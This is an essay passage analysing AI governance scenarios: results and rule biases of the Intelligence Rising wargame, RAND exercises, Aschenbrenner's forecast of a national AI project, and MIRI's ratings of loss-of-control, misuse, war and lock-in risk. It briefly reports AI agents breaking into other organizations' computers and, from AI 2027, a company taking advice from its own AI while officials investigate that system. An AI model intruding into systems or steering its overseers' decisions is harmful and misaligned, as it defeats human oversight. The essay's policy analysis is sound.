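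No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. If real executives behaved the same way under pressure, a partnership that left them the final decision would do little to prevent loss of control.

### How the rules shape the results

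Some of these results follow from the rules of the game. When several teams built the most advanced AI, each rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. If each roll had a one-in-six chance of failure, the overall risk would be about 17% with one team, 31% with two and 52% with four. A merger would therefore look safer in the game even if real developers' risks were closely linked.

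The rules also made nationalization difficult for American players, who had to pass an extra test representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. This is a reasonable picture of American law, but the designers built the difficulty into the game, so the rarity of American nationalizations is not independent evidence that nationalization would be hard.

Players may also take more risks than real leaders because the game ends. Unlike a president, a player who attacks China on the last turn doesn't have to deal with the consequences. The games may therefore exaggerate how often the losing side would attack.

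No team plays Congress, the courts or the voters, so the game is of little use for studying how power might become concentrated within a country. Most players were also young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, which helps explain why Chinese nationalization turned out relatively well. Players who knew Chinese politics better might have portrayed it differently.

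Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. The three facilitators who supplied the lessons had also designed the game, and they had written reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments study nationalization early and prepare legal options, with safeguards, so that nobody has to improvise in a crisis. The rushed hiring of airport screeners after September 11 supports that advice. But a president who already had the legal power to nationalize would find it easier to do so when a milder measure would be enough.

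Officials may also disagree about what has happened, as RAND's exercises illustrate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures. After an AI disaster, officials could similarly skip important checks because of an unsettled disagreement about definitions.

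### Aschenbrenner's forecast two and a half years later

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He expected that once officials understood its military importance, they would bring the leading developers into a joint effort, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement would look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than a formal nationalization.

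In December 2026 no such project existed. The nearest thing was the Super Intelligence Force, which had no known power over training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI still competed with each other and sold their models to the public. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, the opposite of what one would expect from Aschenbrenner's reasoning.

The forecast still has two years to come true, and it is vague enough that people may disagree about whether it has. Aschenbrenner's supporters might count a very large defense contract as "some form" of project, while his critics would insist on a merger.

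In 2026, officials knew that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers but chose voluntary promises, which suggests that awareness alone will not produce a takeover. But Aschenbrenner also expected the government to react late and clumsily, as it had to the coronavirus. In early 2020, weeks of warnings changed little, and then governments closed much of the economy within days. An AI disaster could prompt a similarly sudden response.

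### A national project that could stop itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written by two members of its governance team, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue much as they do now. In the US National Project, the US government takes increasing control of American AI development and races to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. The government might merge all the leading developers or back one of them. In the third scenario, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. In the fourth, they build an "Off Switch", the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually use it.

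They rate the main dangers of each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, replacing private competition with a national project would greatly reduce misuse but increase the risks of war and dictatorship. The risk of losing control would stay high because the project would be racing other countries. The ratings are judgments, and they are too coarse to show which of the first two scenarios is more dangerous, since "high" could mean a 50% risk of losing control in one and 90% in the other.

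Barnett and Scher list seven ways the national project could fail. It could lose its lead to China, let dangerous abilities spread to terrorists, start a war, run into technical limits, build misaligned AI, fail to turn its AI into a decisive advantage, or end in a seizure of power. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. But some failures, such as running out of chips or ideas, would be harmless.

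Barnett and Scher like one feature of the scenario. Once the government had centralized American AI development, slowing or stopping it might be simpler because fewer developers would have to coordinate. The project's leaders could also switch to developing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt if they decided that their strategy was too dangerous.

A merger could make it easier to stop. If five companies each had an independent 60% chance of agreeing to stop, all five would agree only about 8% of the time. A single project would be more likely to stop even if its leaders had only a 20% chance of agreeing. But a government powerful enough to merge five companies could also order all five to stop, so the merger may add little. The project's leaders would also have more to lose than any company does now, and Barnett and Scher recognize that these leaders might have to give up power.

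A halt in the United States would also leave China free to continue, which is why Barnett and Scher want countries to build the Off Switch together. They disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about time. He wants a national project to continue through the period when AI rapidly improves itself, using part of its lead for safety. Barnett and Scher think the safety problems may take years or decades to solve, and no developer has a lead that long.

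### Why a convincing story is weak evidence of likelihood

The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for the US government, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Other players can think of them, and so can a writer who has to explain what happens next. In *AI 2027*, for example, the company OpenBrain asks its own AI how to manage its relationship with the government. During a takeover, the company's managers might therefore be getting advice from the system that officials were investigating, and officials who used the same model would be too. Government takeovers of steelworks and banks never posed this problem. A government could prepare for it cheaply by keeping another developer's model available for emergencies.

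Stories are much less useful for estimating probabilities, because added details make an event easier to picture but less likely to happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group gave higher estimates for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, although this could not be more likely than the break alone. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* requires a leak, a cautious vote, a forced transfer of chips and a successful repair of the AI, and a reader could find each step plausible but still be wrong to expect all of them.

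Even if an exact count showed that players of Intelligence Rising had nationalized a developer in 17 of the 43 games, the 40% rate would describe only those players under those rules. A more useful exercise would give many groups the same disaster, such as a long blackout caused by one developer's agents. Half the groups, chosen at random, would start with five private companies and the other half with a merged project. The organizers could then repeat the exercise with linked safety risks instead of separate dice rolls. If the merged project did better under both rules, its advantage would at least not result from rolling for each risk separately.
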